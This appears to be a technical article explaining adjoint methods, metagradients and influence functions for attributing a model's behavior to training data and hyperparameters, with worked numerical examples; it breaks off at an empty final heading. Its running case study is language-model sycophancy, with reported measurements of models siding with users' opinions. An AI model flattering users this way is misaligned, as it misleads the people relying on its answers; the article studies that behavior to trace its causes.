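# Adjoint Sensitivity Methods for Tracing How Training Choices Shape a Model's Behavior

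## The adjoint method and how it applies to training

An adjoint method computes how one output of a long calculation depends on all of its inputs, using a single backward pass through the calculation. Engineers and meteorologists developed these methods for physical simulations, but they also apply to training a neural network, a long calculation that starts from random weights and updates them many thousands of times. Its inputs include choices that developers make beforehand, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), the proportions of different kinds of data, or the size of the reward for a certain kind of answer. The adjoint method gives the derivative of a number measured on the finished model with respect to each of these choices. Developers can use these derivatives to estimate how the model's behavior would have shifted if the choices had been slightly different,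 without training a new model for each change.

### Wings and weather

A simulation of the air flowing past an airliner's wing gives the drag for one wing shape, and that shape may depend on thousands of numbers. To reduce the drag, a designer has to know which numbers to change and in which direction. Finding out by changing them one at a time and rerunning the simulation would take thousands of simulations. Jameson (1988), in *Aerodynamic Design via Control Theory*, noted that an existing design method, which evaluated candidate shapes with a flow program, became "extremely expensive" as the number of parameters grew.

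Jameson's alternative applied optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system toward a goal, to the shape of the wing. To first order, the effect of any small change of shape on the design objective is the inner product of that change with a gradient, which is found by solving one adjoint equation. The gradient is the same for every change, so one solution covers them all. *Adjoint Methods for Aeronautical Design* (Giles, 2001) credits Pironneau, rather than Jameson, with the first use of adjoint equations for design in fluid dynamics.

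Weather forecasting has the same structure. The inputs are temperatures, winds and pressures at every point of a grid, and the output of interest might be the forecast's average error over some region. A meteorologist can perturb the starting conditions and rerun the forecast, which shows how every aspect of the forecast responds to that one perturbation. Running the model's adjoint instead estimates how one aspect of the forecast responds to every possible small perturbation (Errico, 1997, *What Is an Adjoint Model?*). Since November 1997, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has used the adjoint to adjust the starting state of its forecasts so that they fit recent observations (Andersson and Thépaut, 2008, *ECMWF's 4D-Var data assimilation system*).

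### The backward recurrence

To use the method on training, write training as a repeated update:

$$s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, z), \qquad t = 0, 1, \dots, T-1.$$

Here $s_t$ is the *training state* at step $t$, which consists of the model's weights and whatever the optimizer stores from earlier steps. The Adam optimizer, for example, keeps two running averages for every weight. The vector $z$ holds the *metaparameters*, the training choices written as continuous numbers. The function $h_t$ is one update, with that step's batch of data built into it. The *measurement* $\phi(s_T)$, taken at the end of training, is a differentiable number that represents the behavior in question, such as the model's loss on a set of test questions. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) uses this notation and calls the derivative of $\phi(s_T)$ with respect to $z$ the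 *metagradient*. Other authors call it a hypergradient.

Each update has two Jacobians, which are tables of first derivatives with one row for each output of a function and one column for each input. The first, $\partial h_t/\partial s_t$, describes how the new state responds to the old one, and the second, $\partial h_t/\partial z$, describes how it responds directly to the metaparameters. For plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the first Jacobian is $I - \eta H_t$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_t$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes the loss's curvature. Second derivatives appear because the method differentiates an update that already contains a gradient.

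Now define the *adjoint* at step $t$ as the row vector

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\partial \phi(s_T)}{\partial s_t}.$$

This is how much the final measurement would change, per unit, if someone reached in at step $t$, altered the state a little, and let training carry on as before. At the very end it is just the ordinary gradient of the measurement, $\lambda_T = \partial\phi/\partial s_T$. One step earlier, a change to $s_t$ can affect the outcome only through $s_{t+1}$, so the chain rule gives

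$$\lambda_t = \lambda_{t+1}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial s_t}.$$

That is the whole recurrence. Starting from $\lambda_T$, it yields the adjoint at every earlier step.

Getting from there to the metagradient takes one more observation. A small change $dz$ in the metaparameters acts on every step of training. At step $t$ it shifts the next state directly by $(\partial h_t/\partial z)\,dz$, and $\lambda_{t+1}$ converts that shift into a change in the final measurement, with all its later consequences included. Adding up the steps gives

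$$\frac{d\phi(s_T)}{dz} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \lambda_{t+1}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial z}.$$

(If the starting weights also depend on $z$, the sum gains a term $\lambda_0\, ds_0/dz$.)

For a model with a billion weights, $\partial h_t/\partial s_t$ would have at least $10^{18}$ entries, so nobody computes the full matrix. The recurrence needs only the product of a row vector with this matrix. *Automatic differentiation* software computes that product directly by breaking the program that computes $h_t$ into elementary operations with known derivatives and combining those derivatives by the chain rule. This takes a small constant multiple of the computation needed to run the program.

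The adjoint method is the same algorithm as backpropagation. Ordinary backpropagation goes backward through the layers of a network to obtain the gradient for one update, while the adjoint calculation goes backward through the updates, from last to first. Each update contains an ordinary backpropagation. The adjoint calculation also needs the training states in reverse order, so the program has to store or recompute them.

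### An example by hand

Suppose a model consists of a single weight $\theta$ and trains on two data sources. The first source pulls the weight toward 0, with loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$, and the second pulls it toward 1, with loss $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$. A share $w$ of the data comes from the second source. The gradient of the mixed loss is $(1-w)\theta + w(\theta - 1) = \theta - w$, so each step of gradient descent is

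$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta(\theta_t - w).$$

If training starts at $\theta_0 = 0$ and takes 20 steps with $\eta = 0.1$ and $w = 0.5$, the weight climbs toward 0.5 and ends at $0.5\,(1 - 0.9^{20}) = 0.439$.

Suppose we measure the final weight and want to know how it depends on the share $w$. The two Jacobians are scalars, $\partial h/\partial\theta = 1 - \eta = 0.9$ and $\partial h/\partial w = \eta = 0.1$. The adjoint therefore starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.9 at each step back, and each training step contributes 0.1 times the adjoint just after it to the derivative with respect to $w$.

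| Training step | Adjoint after the step | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (last) | 1.000 | 0.1000 | 0.100 |
| 19 | 0.900 | 0.0900 | 0.190 |
| 18 | 0.810 | 0.0810 | 0.271 |
| 17 | 0.729 | 0.0729 | 0.344 |
| 16 | 0.656 | 0.0656 | 0.410 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 11 | 0.387 | 0.0387 | 0.651 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 1 (first) | 0.135 | 0.0135 | 0.878 |

The derivative is 0.878, so raising the second source's share from 0.5 to 0.6 should raise the final weight by 0.088. Retraining with the new share gives a final weight of 0.527, which matches the prediction. The match is exact only because this toy model is linear in $w$. The table also shows that the mixture at the last step affects the final weight more than seven times as much as the mixture at the first, because each later update multiplies the effect of earlier ones by 0.9. In a real network, this factor is a matrix that changes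 from step to step, and it can stretch the adjoint as well as shrink it, sometimes until the derivative explodes.

The same backward pass gives the derivative with respect to the learning rate. Only the direct effect differs. It is now $\partial h/\partial\eta = w - \theta_t$, the distance the weight still has to move. This distance starts at 0.5 and shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step, while the adjoint grows by a factor of 1/0.9. These changes cancel, so each of the 20 steps contributes 0.0675, for a total of 1.351. Raising the learning rate adds the most movement in the early steps, but later training erases most of it, while nearly all of the small movement added near the end survives.

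### What it costs, and when something else is cheaper

There are two other standard ways to get these derivatives, and for some questions they are the better choice.

The simplest method is *finite differences*. We train once as normal, then once more for each metaparameter with a small nudge to its value, and divide the change in the measurement by the size of the nudge. With $P$ metaparameters this takes $P + 1$ training runs. It needs no special software, and every run shows the true effect of an actual change. But the derivative estimate depends on the size of the nudge. In the example, raising $\eta$ by 0.01 gives an estimate of 1.217 and raising it by 0.001 gives 1.337, while the true value is 1.351. Making the nudge too small makes the estimate worse, because the computer is then subtracting two nearly equal numbers and rounding error dominates. *Differentiable Programming for Differential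 Equations* (Sapienza, Bolibar and colleagues, 2024) shows this on a simple oscillator with a known solution, where the error is smallest for a nudge of about one millionth and grows on either side.

*Forward mode*, or the tangent method, carries the effect of one small change along with training. Let $v_t$ be the derivative of the state at step $t$ with respect to a single metaparameter $z_j$. It starts at zero (unless the starting weights depend on $z_j$) and obeys

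$$v_{t+1} = \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial s_t}\,v_t + \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial z_j}.$$

One pass gives $v_T$, the response of the entire final state. The response of each measurement is then an inner product with $v_T$, which takes almost no extra compute, but each additional metaparameter requires another pass. Forward mode and the adjoint give identical derivatives. Ni and Talnikar (2019), in *Linear Range in Gradient Descent*, prove this directly for a layered network, where layers take the place of training steps, by showing that both formulas add up the same products of Jacobians and that changing the order of summation turns one into the other.

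Giles has an even shorter argument, which also explains the costs. Suppose $u$ solves the linear system $Mu = f$, and the goal is the number $g^\top u$. Solve $M^\top v = g$ instead. Then

$$v^\top f = v^\top M u = (M^\top v)^\top u = g^\top u,$$

so $v^\top f$ is the same number. For training, $M$ stacks the linearized steps into one large system, $f$ holds the direct effects of one metaparameter, and $g$ holds the gradient of one measurement. A new metaparameter changes only $f$, so the old $v$ still works. A new measurement changes $g$, and then someone has to solve for a new $v$. Forward mode therefore needs one pass per metaparameter, and the adjoint method needs one per measurement.

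| Question | Finite differences | Forward mode | Adjoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P$ metaparameters, $Q$ measurements | $P+1$ runs | $P$ passes | $Q$ passes |
| 3 hyperparameters, 1,000 measurements | 4 runs | 3 passes | 1,000 passes |
| 50,000 example weights, 1 measurement | 50,001 runs | 50,000 passes | 1 pass |

With three hyperparameters and a thousand separate test results, the adjoint is a terrible choice. Forward mode wins, and finite differences are nearly as cheap. (If only the average of the thousand results matters, that average is a single measurement and one adjoint pass is enough.)

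The last row shows why the adjoint method is worth using. If we give each of 50,000 training examples a weight and want to know how one behavior depends on each weight, finite differences take almost six years at an hour per training run. The adjoint method takes one backward pass, which requires a small multiple of the original run's arithmetic however many weights there are. Sapienza and colleagues trace this observation, usually called the cheap gradient principle, to Phil Wolfe. The adjoint method's drawback is memory, because it can't discard each state after computing the next one, as forward mode can.

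### Differentiating the steps themselves

The method described so far, the *discrete* adjoint, differentiates the updates that the computer actually performed. In his work on wings, Jameson started with the differential equations for the flow, derived an adjoint differential equation from them on paper, and only then worked out how to solve it on a computer. This is the *continuous* adjoint. The two approaches generally give different numbers. Sapienza and colleagues expect them to converge on the same answer as the simulation's numerical error shrinks, but real simulations stop well short of that limit.

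The example with two data sources becomes continuous if the learning rate shrinks and the number of steps grows while their product stays at $0.1 \times 20 = 2$. The updates then approach the differential equation $d\theta/d\tau = -(\theta - w)$, running from $\tau = 0$ to $\tau = 2$. Its adjoint equation is $d\lambda/d\tau = \lambda$, solved backward from $\lambda(2) = 1$, and the derivative of the final weight with respect to $w$ is $1 - e^{-2} = 0.865$. The correct derivative for the original 20 steps was 0.878. Solving the adjoint equation more accurately would not close this gap, because 0.865 is already the correct derivative for the continuous process.

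Even a gap that small can matter a lot in gradient-based optimization. *A robust, discrete-gradient descent procedure for optimisation with time-dependent PDE and norm constraints* (2022) compares the continuous and discrete gradients on a fluid problem. Optimization with the continuous gradient seemed to converge faster, since that gradient shrank almost to zero. At the same point, the discrete gradient was six orders of magnitude larger, so the optimizer had not found a stationary point of the simulation.

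Aeronautical engineers have disagreed about which adjoint to use, and Giles, who prefers the discrete one, treats the choice as partly a matter of taste. The continuous adjoint makes the physical meaning of the adjoint variables clearer, and its program is simpler and needs less memory. Real airflow also obeys the differential equation, while the simulation only approximates it, so an engineer can reasonably care more about the equation than about the code. Even so, most current methods for differentiating physics simulations work on discrete objects, according to the survey *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026).

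The case for the discrete adjoint is much stronger in training than in airflow simulation, because the training updates are the actual process that produced the model, not an approximation to an underlying one. How the model would have come out differently therefore depends on those updates, with their finite learning rate, particular batches and optimizer state. Machine learning does use continuous adjoints, but mostly for other purposes. For instance, *Standalone Neural ODEs with Sensitivity Analysis* (Jaroudi, Malý and colleagues, 2022) treats a network's depth as continuous time and derives an adjoint equation that runs backward through the layers. That network is still trained in separate steps, and a metagradient has to go back through each of them.

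## Turning a question about behavior into a derivative

A question like "why does this model flatter its users?" doesn't specify a measurement, a set of metaparameters or an alternative training run to compare with the real one. A researcher has to choose all three before computing a metagradient.

### Choosing the measurement

Researchers usually measure flattery by letting a model answer freely and having a second model judge the answers. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three such tests on open models at successive stages of training. The results differed even in the direction of change. From the end of pretraining to its final version, SmolLM3, a small language model, became less likely to drop a correct answer when the user pushed back (66% to 43%) but more likely to side with the user's stated opinions (71% to 92%). So we need a narrower definition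 of flattery before we can say definitely what causes it.

A judge's verdict has no useful derivative with respect to the model's weights. A language model computes probabilities for the next token (a word or part of one), a program draws a token at random, and the process repeats. If the random numbers used for the draws stay fixed, a tiny change to the weights almost always leaves every token the same, so the verdict doesn't change and its derivative is zero. Occasionally a token changes, and then the verdict can jump.

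The *average* verdict over all possible answers does change smoothly, because the probabilities do. If $v(y)$ is the verdict on answer $y$ to prompt $x$, then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[v(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[v(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Reinforcement learning relies on the same identity. Here, we sample answers from the trained model, have the judge score them, and hold both the answers and the scores fixed. The average of $v(y)\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ over these answers can serve as the measurement because the adjoint method uses only its gradient at the final weights. But the estimate is noisy, and any kind of flattery that doesn't appear in the sample contributes nothing to it.

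Most attribution work takes the simpler approach of choosing the text in advance. It might then measure the text's log-probability or the model's loss on it, which is the negative log-probability, usually averaged over tokens. *BXRL* (2026), which studies agents trained by reinforcement learning, starts with the log-probability of one action in one situation and notes that any differentiable measure of behavior can replace it.

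For flattery, a difference works better than a single log-probability, which can also rise because the model has become more fluent in general. Yang and colleagues used prompts in which a user describes their views and then asks a question with two options, A and B. The flattering and unflattering answers differ only in the final letter. (They used these pairs to find a direction in the model's internal activity, but the pairs would also serve as a measurement.) Averaged over $N$ prompts, it is

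$$\phi = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(\ell_j^{\text{flatter}} - \ell_j^{\text{other}}\big),$$

where the $\ell$'s are logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The flattering option should be A about half the time, or $\phi$ will partly measure a fondness for the letter A.

Logits also remain sensitive to changes when the model is already confident. When the probability of an answer rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the loss falls by only 0.009, but the logit, or log-odds, rises from 4.6 to 6.9. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) build their attribution method on the logit. They start from logistic regression, where the logit is linear in the weights, so a first-order prediction of it holds over a longer range.

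Some measurements fail completely. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) points out that if the measurement is the training loss and training has reached a minimum, the gradient is zero and so is every example's score.

All these substitutes measure only a few of the thousands of ways a model can flatter. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that attributing a single response favors training examples that share its wording over examples that teach the behavior. They instead find a direction $\mathbf v$ in the model's activations that tracks a concept such as sycophancy, and measure $\langle \mathbf v, a(x)\rangle$, how far the activations $a(x)$ on a test input point in that direction. This measure depends less on wording, but it assumes that the direction causally affects what the model writes.

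### Making training choices continuous

A document is either in the training set or not, so there is no derivative with respect to its inclusion. The usual remedy, which *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) uses, is to multiply each example's loss by a weight $w_i$, where 1 means normal training and 0 means the example is absent. The derivative at $w_i = 1$ then predicts that removing the example changes $\phi$ by $-\partial\phi/\partial w_i$. The method also works for a document that was not in the training set, by adding it to a batch with weight 0, which leaves training unchanged, and taking the derivative there.

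Weights for whole data sources follow directly. If one number $c_k$ multiplies the loss of every example in source $k$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial\phi}{\partial c_k} = \sum_{i\in k}\frac{\partial\phi}{\partial w_i}$$

when every weight starts at 1. This relaxation changes how strongly the model learns from the examples it saw. Raising a source's share by drawing more documents from it would also bring in new documents, and the derivative has no information about those.

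The learning rate is already continuous, but a schedule may contain a different value for each of 100,000 steps. The schedule is easier to read if it sets the rate at a few *keypoints* and interpolates between them. The derivative for a keypoint is then the sum of the derivatives for the nearby steps, each multiplied by the keypoint's interpolation weight at that step.

Other choices have no natural continuous version. Adding a layer or changing the tokenizer gives a model with a different set of weights, so there is no small step from one model to the other. Batch size and data order are also discrete. Two optimizers can be blended by averaging their updates, but the derivative then measures the effect of adding a small amount of one to the other, which may be of little use in predicting the effect of switching. For such choices, it makes more sense to retrain.

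The choice of metaparameters also limits which causes the derivatives can reveal. Yang and colleagues found that models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high before preference training as after it, although many researchers blame sycophancy on this stage, in which models learn from people's ratings of answers. Derivatives with respect to the preference data alone would still rank that data from most to least responsible, but the ranking would leave out the earlier causes of most of the sycophancy.

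### This model, or models like it

Two runs on the same data produce different models, because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. Let $f(\mathbf w)$ be the measurement after training with example weights $\mathbf w$, and $\hat f(\mathbf w)$ an attribution method's prediction of it. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error over training randomness into two parts:

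$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \underbrace{\big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2}_{\text{reducible}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f - \mathbb{E}[f])^2\big]}_{\text{irreducible}}.$$

A better method can shrink the reducible part of the error but not the irreducible part, which is the variance between runs. If $\phi$ typically varies by 0.3 from run to run and removing a document shifts its average by 0.05, even a perfect prediction of the average will usually miss the value in a given run by far more than 0.05.

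Their answer is *single-model attribution*, which fixes the starting weights, the batches and every other source of randomness, and predicts how this particular run would have turned out with different data. This makes the irreducible error zero. It is the right target for a developer who has released a model that flatters and wants to know whether *that* model would still flatter if it had been trained without certain documents.

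In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) think the target should be the whole distribution of models that training can produce. An example's influence could then be the change it makes to the average measurement, to the variance, or to the distribution as a whole. If a document makes half of all runs more flattering and the other half less so by the same amount, its effect on the average is zero, but it still matters a good deal to anyone about to start a run, because it will change how flattering their model is. In a demonstration on a small network, they predicted the distribution of models that would result from removing some of the training data. Their prediction was closer to the distribution of models retrained without that data than the original distribution was.

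They also have two objections to fixing the seed, the number that determines the random choices. With a constant batch size, deleting one example moves later examples forward, which changes the batches even though the seed is the same. Setting the example's weight to zero instead of deleting it easily fixes this. The more serious objection is that training can be chaotic, so a small change leads to quite different model weights, and a derivative taken around the original run then predicts the effect of the change incorrectly. Ilyas and Engstrom accept this and restrict their method to training procedures that respond smoothly to small changes, where it predicts the effects of small deletions almost perfectly.

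Averaging good single-model predictions over many seeds gives a good prediction of average behavior, but single-model predictions can't be recovered from the average. A developer choosing data for the next model, however, has no particular run to explain, so a method that gets only the distribution right is enough.

Outsiders often have neither option, because they can download a model's weights but not its training history. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2025) argue that outsiders must then ask how sensitive the finished model is to an example, rather than how much the example contributed to it. For their reference test, they train the model further, once on all the data and once without the example, and average the difference over random orderings of the data. They subtract the run on all the data because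 most models haven't fully converged, so extra training would change them even with no example removed.

Sensitivity can differ a lot from contribution. A document that started the habit of flattery may hardly matter to further training if thousands of later documents now sustain it. Existing gradient methods were mixed even as estimates of sensitivity. Wei and colleagues found that the simplest ones matched the results of further training well at first, but less well as it went on. The matches were much weaker on images and text than on tables of data.

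### Removing an example once or throughout

"Without this document" is still ambiguous if training uses the document several times. Whole-run leave-one-out removes it everywhere. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, study *trajectory-specific* leave-one-out, which removes it from the update at one step $t$ and leaves all other batches alone:

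$$\Delta_t = \phi(s'_T) - \phi(s_T),$$

where $s'_T$ is the final state of the altered run. When each example appears only once and the batches stay fixed, the two definitions agree.

In the earlier example with two data sources, suppose we remove the second source, which pulls the weight toward 1, from a single step. Removing it at step 1 lowers the final weight by 0.007, and removing it at step 20 lowers it by 0.028, so the same data has four times the effect at the end. Standard influence functions can't show this difference because they use only the final weights. As Wang and colleagues note, they give duplicate examples the same score wherever those examples appear in training.

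The 20 one-step effects add up to a drop of 0.287, but removing the source from all 20 steps lowers the weight by 0.439, to zero. Full removal has a larger effect because the source's later appearances partly make up for a single missed step, and full removal eliminates those appearances too. The metagradient with respect to the source's weight also predicts a drop of 0.287, because a derivative adds up the separate effects.

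Checking the estimated effect of either kind of removal requires rerunning training. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, used one-step removals as the ground truth for their estimates. For whole-run removal, *LoRIF* (2026) compares runs with the same starting weights and batches, shrinks the affected batch from eight examples to seven so that the other examples stay in place, and averages over seeds.

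### Scoring predictions with the LDS

Removing examples one at a time is expensive and the effects are tiny, so most papers test predictions about larger deletions. The standard test is the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all the same size.
2. Retrain on each subset and record the measurement.
3. Predict each measurement by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset.
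4. Compute the Spearman correlation, which compares the ranking of the predictions with the ranking of the results.
5. Repeat for other measurements, such as the loss on each test example, and average.

Suppose there are four training documents, with scores of 0.8 for A, 0.5 for B, 0.1 for C and −0.3 for D. Five subsets of two documents might give these invented results:

| Documents kept | Predicted sum | Result of retraining | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
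|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1 | 2 |
| A, C | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2 | 1 |
| B, C | 0.6 | 1.9 | 3 | 3 |
| A, D | 0.5 | 1.4 | 4 | 4 |
| C, D | −0.2 | 0.3 | 5 | 5 |

Two ranks are off by one, so the squared differences sum to 2 and the score is

$$1 - \frac{6\times 2}{5\,(5^2-1)} = 0.9.$$

Multiplying every attribution score by 1,000 would leave the LDS at 0.9, because the LDS depends only on order. In practice, two established methods gave predictions of the wrong order of magnitude, and Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to fit them on the same plot as the true losses.

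Training noise lowers the LDS. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, define the target as the expected result over seeds, which evaluators approximate by averaging $R$ retrained models per subset. If $\lambda$ is the variance due to seeds divided by the variance due to the choice of subset, noise divides the Pearson correlation by $\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$, and the rank correlation shrinks similarly. They estimated $\lambda$ at 3.43 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and at 0.19 and 0.39 for two language tasks. A flawless attribution on CIFAR-10 would therefore reach a correlation of about 0.48 with one seed per subset and about 0.77 with five. An LDS from a single-model test, which lacks this noise, isn't comparable with one from a test that varies the seed.

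A high LDS on random removals is also weak evidence that a method can predict the effect of targeted ones. If ten documents teach a model to flatter and each subset keeps half the data, all ten are missing from only about one subset in a thousand. The test therefore gives almost no evidence about removing all ten, which is what a developer would want to do. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) raises a related problem for image generators. When a concept appears in more than half the images, deleting half the data leaves plenty of examples, so those images look less influential than they are.

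Adding up scores can go badly wrong for groups of similar examples. In linear regression, *Most Influential Subset Selection* proves that removing $c$ copies of a data point has

$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of removing one, where $h$ is the point's leverage, a measure of how strongly it can pull the fitted line. With three copies and $h = 0.3$, the ratio is 21 instead of 3. The paper asks whether a high LDS might therefore reward methods for fitting a flawed assumption of additivity. That seems slightly unfair, since the retrained models are real and any interactions do affect their results. The trouble is more that random subsets rarely isolate the interactions that matter most.

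*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) tests this with a small transformer trained on different combinations of 24 groups of data. A predictor with a separate additive effect for each group, fitted to 1,024 combinations, had a typical error of 1.18 nats (units of log-probability) for removing one group and 2.74 for removing every group that taught a needed fact. A predictor that allows for interactions between groups reduced these errors to 0.56 and 1.40. Joint removals were still harder to predict, though part of the gap may be due to their larger effects.

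A more direct check is to delete the examples that the attribution ranks highest and retrain. Kowal and colleagues do this, then have a language model judge the retrained model's free-form answers. They can use the judge's verdict for this final test even though it was no use as a measurement.

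## Implicit differentiation at the end of training

*Implicit differentiation* uses only the final weights, whereas the backward recurrence needs every training state. It assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and calculates how that minimum moves when a metaparameter changes. The calculation doesn't depend on the path to the minimum, so it needs much less storage and computation. But large networks rarely reach a minimum in training, so researchers have had to work out what the result means when the assumption fails.

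### The formula

Let $L(\theta, z)$ be the training loss and $\theta^*(z)$ the weights that minimize it. At a minimum the gradient is zero:

$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta^*(z), z) = 0.$$

This stays true as $z$ changes and the minimum moves with it, so the derivative of the left side with respect to $z$ is zero too. The metaparameters affect the left side directly and also by moving the minimum, and the chain rule gives

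$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{dz} + \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta\,\partial z} = 0,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian at the minimum. If $H$ is invertible, we can solve for $d\theta^*/dz$ and multiply by the gradient of the measurement:

$$\frac{d\phi}{dz} = -\,\nabla_\theta\phi^\top\, H^{-1}\, \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta\,\partial z}.$$

The last factor, the mixed derivative, is how much the loss gradient with respect to the weights changes when each metaparameter changes. The inverse Hessian converts this gradient change into a change in the weights. For the same gradient change, the weights move further in a direction where the loss is nearly flat than in one where it curves steeply.

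When the metaparameter is the weight $w_i$ of one example in an average over $N$ examples, the mixed derivative is that example's own gradient divided by $N$. The formula is then the *influence function*,

$$\frac{d\phi}{dw_i} = -\frac1N\,\nabla_\theta\phi^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\theta \ell_i,$$

which statisticians developed in the 1970s and which Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought to deep learning. The minus sign is easy to lose. If $\phi$ is the loss on a test question and the training example pulls the weights in a direction that helps with that question, the derivative is negative, because more weight on the example lowers the test loss.

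The order of multiplication determines the cost. Starting from the right means solving a linear system for every training example. Starting from the left means solving one system,

$$Hu = \nabla_\theta\phi,$$

and then taking the inner product of $u$ with each example's gradient. This is Giles's argument again, with the Hessian as the matrix, and it makes implicit differentiation an adjoint method.

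*Scalable Identification of Physics-Based and Neural Dynamics from Partial Measurements* (Zhou and Köhler, 2026) applies the same method to an engineering problem, fitting models of moving systems, such as racing cars, to incomplete data. For each candidate model, an inner optimization estimates the system's hidden state, and one adjoint solve differentiates through the result. Together with a solver that exploits the problem's structure in time, this made the gradient calculation up to 215 times faster.

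### When training stops before the minimum

To see what can go wrong, we can give both losses in the earlier example with two data sources a curvature of $h$ instead of 1, so that they become $\tfrac12 h\theta^2$ and $\tfrac12 h(\theta-1)^2$. The minimum is at $\theta = w$ for any $h$. The Hessian is $h$ and the mixed derivative is $-h$, so the implicit derivative of the final weight with respect to $w$ is always 1.

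The derivative through $T$ training steps is $1-(1-\eta h)^T$. With 20 steps and $\eta = 0.1$, that is 0.878 for $h=1$ but only 0.020 for $h=0.01$, so in the second case the implicit derivative is about 50 times too large. The implicit derivative is correct at the minimum, but after 20 steps the weight has covered only 2% of the distance there. It would need about 2,100 steps to cover the 88% that it covers in 20 steps when $h=1$.

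A network's loss has both steep and flat directions, so the size of this error varies between examples and can change their ranking. An example whose gradient lies mainly in flat directions can get an enormous score even though the parameters had barely begun to respond to it when training ended.

There is a neat link between the implicit formula and unrolling. Suppose the weights are already at the minimum and we differentiate through $K$ more steps of gradient descent. The weights stay put, so every step has the same Jacobian, $I-\eta H$, and the backward recurrence gives

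$$-\nabla_\theta\phi^\top\Big[\eta\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}(I-\eta H)^j\Big]\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta\,\partial z}.$$

The bracket contains the first $K$ terms of the *Neumann series* for $H^{-1}$, the matrix version of the geometric series $1/a = \sum_j (1-a)^j$. It converges to $H^{-1}$ if every eigenvalue of $\eta H$ lies between 0 and 2. Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019) prove this equivalence in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* and use it to choose their approximation. In the example, 20 terms with $\eta=0.1$ give exactly 0.878 and 0.020, even though the weight hasn't reached the minimum, because the curvature is the same everywhere. In a network, the Hessian changes during training, so $K$ Neumann terms don't exactly match the last $K$ real steps.

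The Neumann sum reuses the final weights, so its memory use doesn't grow with $K$, while unrolling has to keep or recompute the states. Using the Neumann sum seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. Lorraine and colleagues tuned a small network that altered the training images for an image classifier. Test accuracy was 94.6% with three Neumann terms and 94.7% with three unrolled steps, compared with 94.1% when they replaced the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix and 92.6% with no tuning.

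The same method handled more than 50 million hyperparameters, one weight-decay coefficient for each weight of the image classifier AlexNet. The tuned network fitted 50 validation images perfectly but did much worse on the test set, so the experiment shows that the gradients work, not that anyone should tune this way. In a more practical test on a language model of the period, tuning seven regularization settings brought test perplexity (a measure of prediction error) to 66.4, compared with 69.3 for Bayesian optimization, in less than a fifth of the time. Tuning about 1.7 million settings lowered perplexity only slightly further, to 66.1.

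### What damping does

*Damping* adds a constant $\delta$ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, replacing $H$ with $H+\delta I$. Researchers introduced it for numerical reasons, since it makes an uninvertible matrix invertible if $\delta$ is large enough. But it also changes the answer. In the example, the derivative becomes $h/(h+\delta)$:

| Curvature $h$ | Implicit derivative | With damping $\delta = 0.5$ | 20 real steps |
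|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.952 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.878 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.167 | 0.182 |
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

Damping mostly preserves the response in steep directions and suppresses it in flat ones, much as stopping early does. Setting $\delta=0.5$, which is $1/(\eta T)$, makes damping and early stopping agree where the loss is very flat. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) likewise describes how cutting off the Neumann series after $K$ terms approximates a damped inverse. The two methods agree only roughly. Matching the 20 real steps at $h=1$ requires $\delta=0.138$, which makes the derivative at $h=0.01$ more than three times too large.

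Damping also hides the fact that the derivatives of individual weights may not be uniquely determined. A network with more weights than its data can determine has a continuous set of minima, where its Hessian is singular. Suppose a model outputs $a+b$ and trains to match a target $w$, with loss $\tfrac12(a+b-w)^2$. Every point on the line $a+b=w$ is a minimum. The implicit equation gives only $da/dw + db/dw = 1$, so the derivative of the output is 1 but the derivative of $a$ alone can take any value.

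Vicol and colleagues choose the smallest solution, which they compute with the pseudoinverse of the Hessian. Here that is ½ for each weight, and a tiny amount of damping gives nearly the same result. Gradient descent also reaches this solution, because it always moves $a$ and $b$ by equal amounts. In a real network, though, movement along the valley generally depends on the path training took, which the final Hessian does not record.

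### Approximating the inverse Hessian

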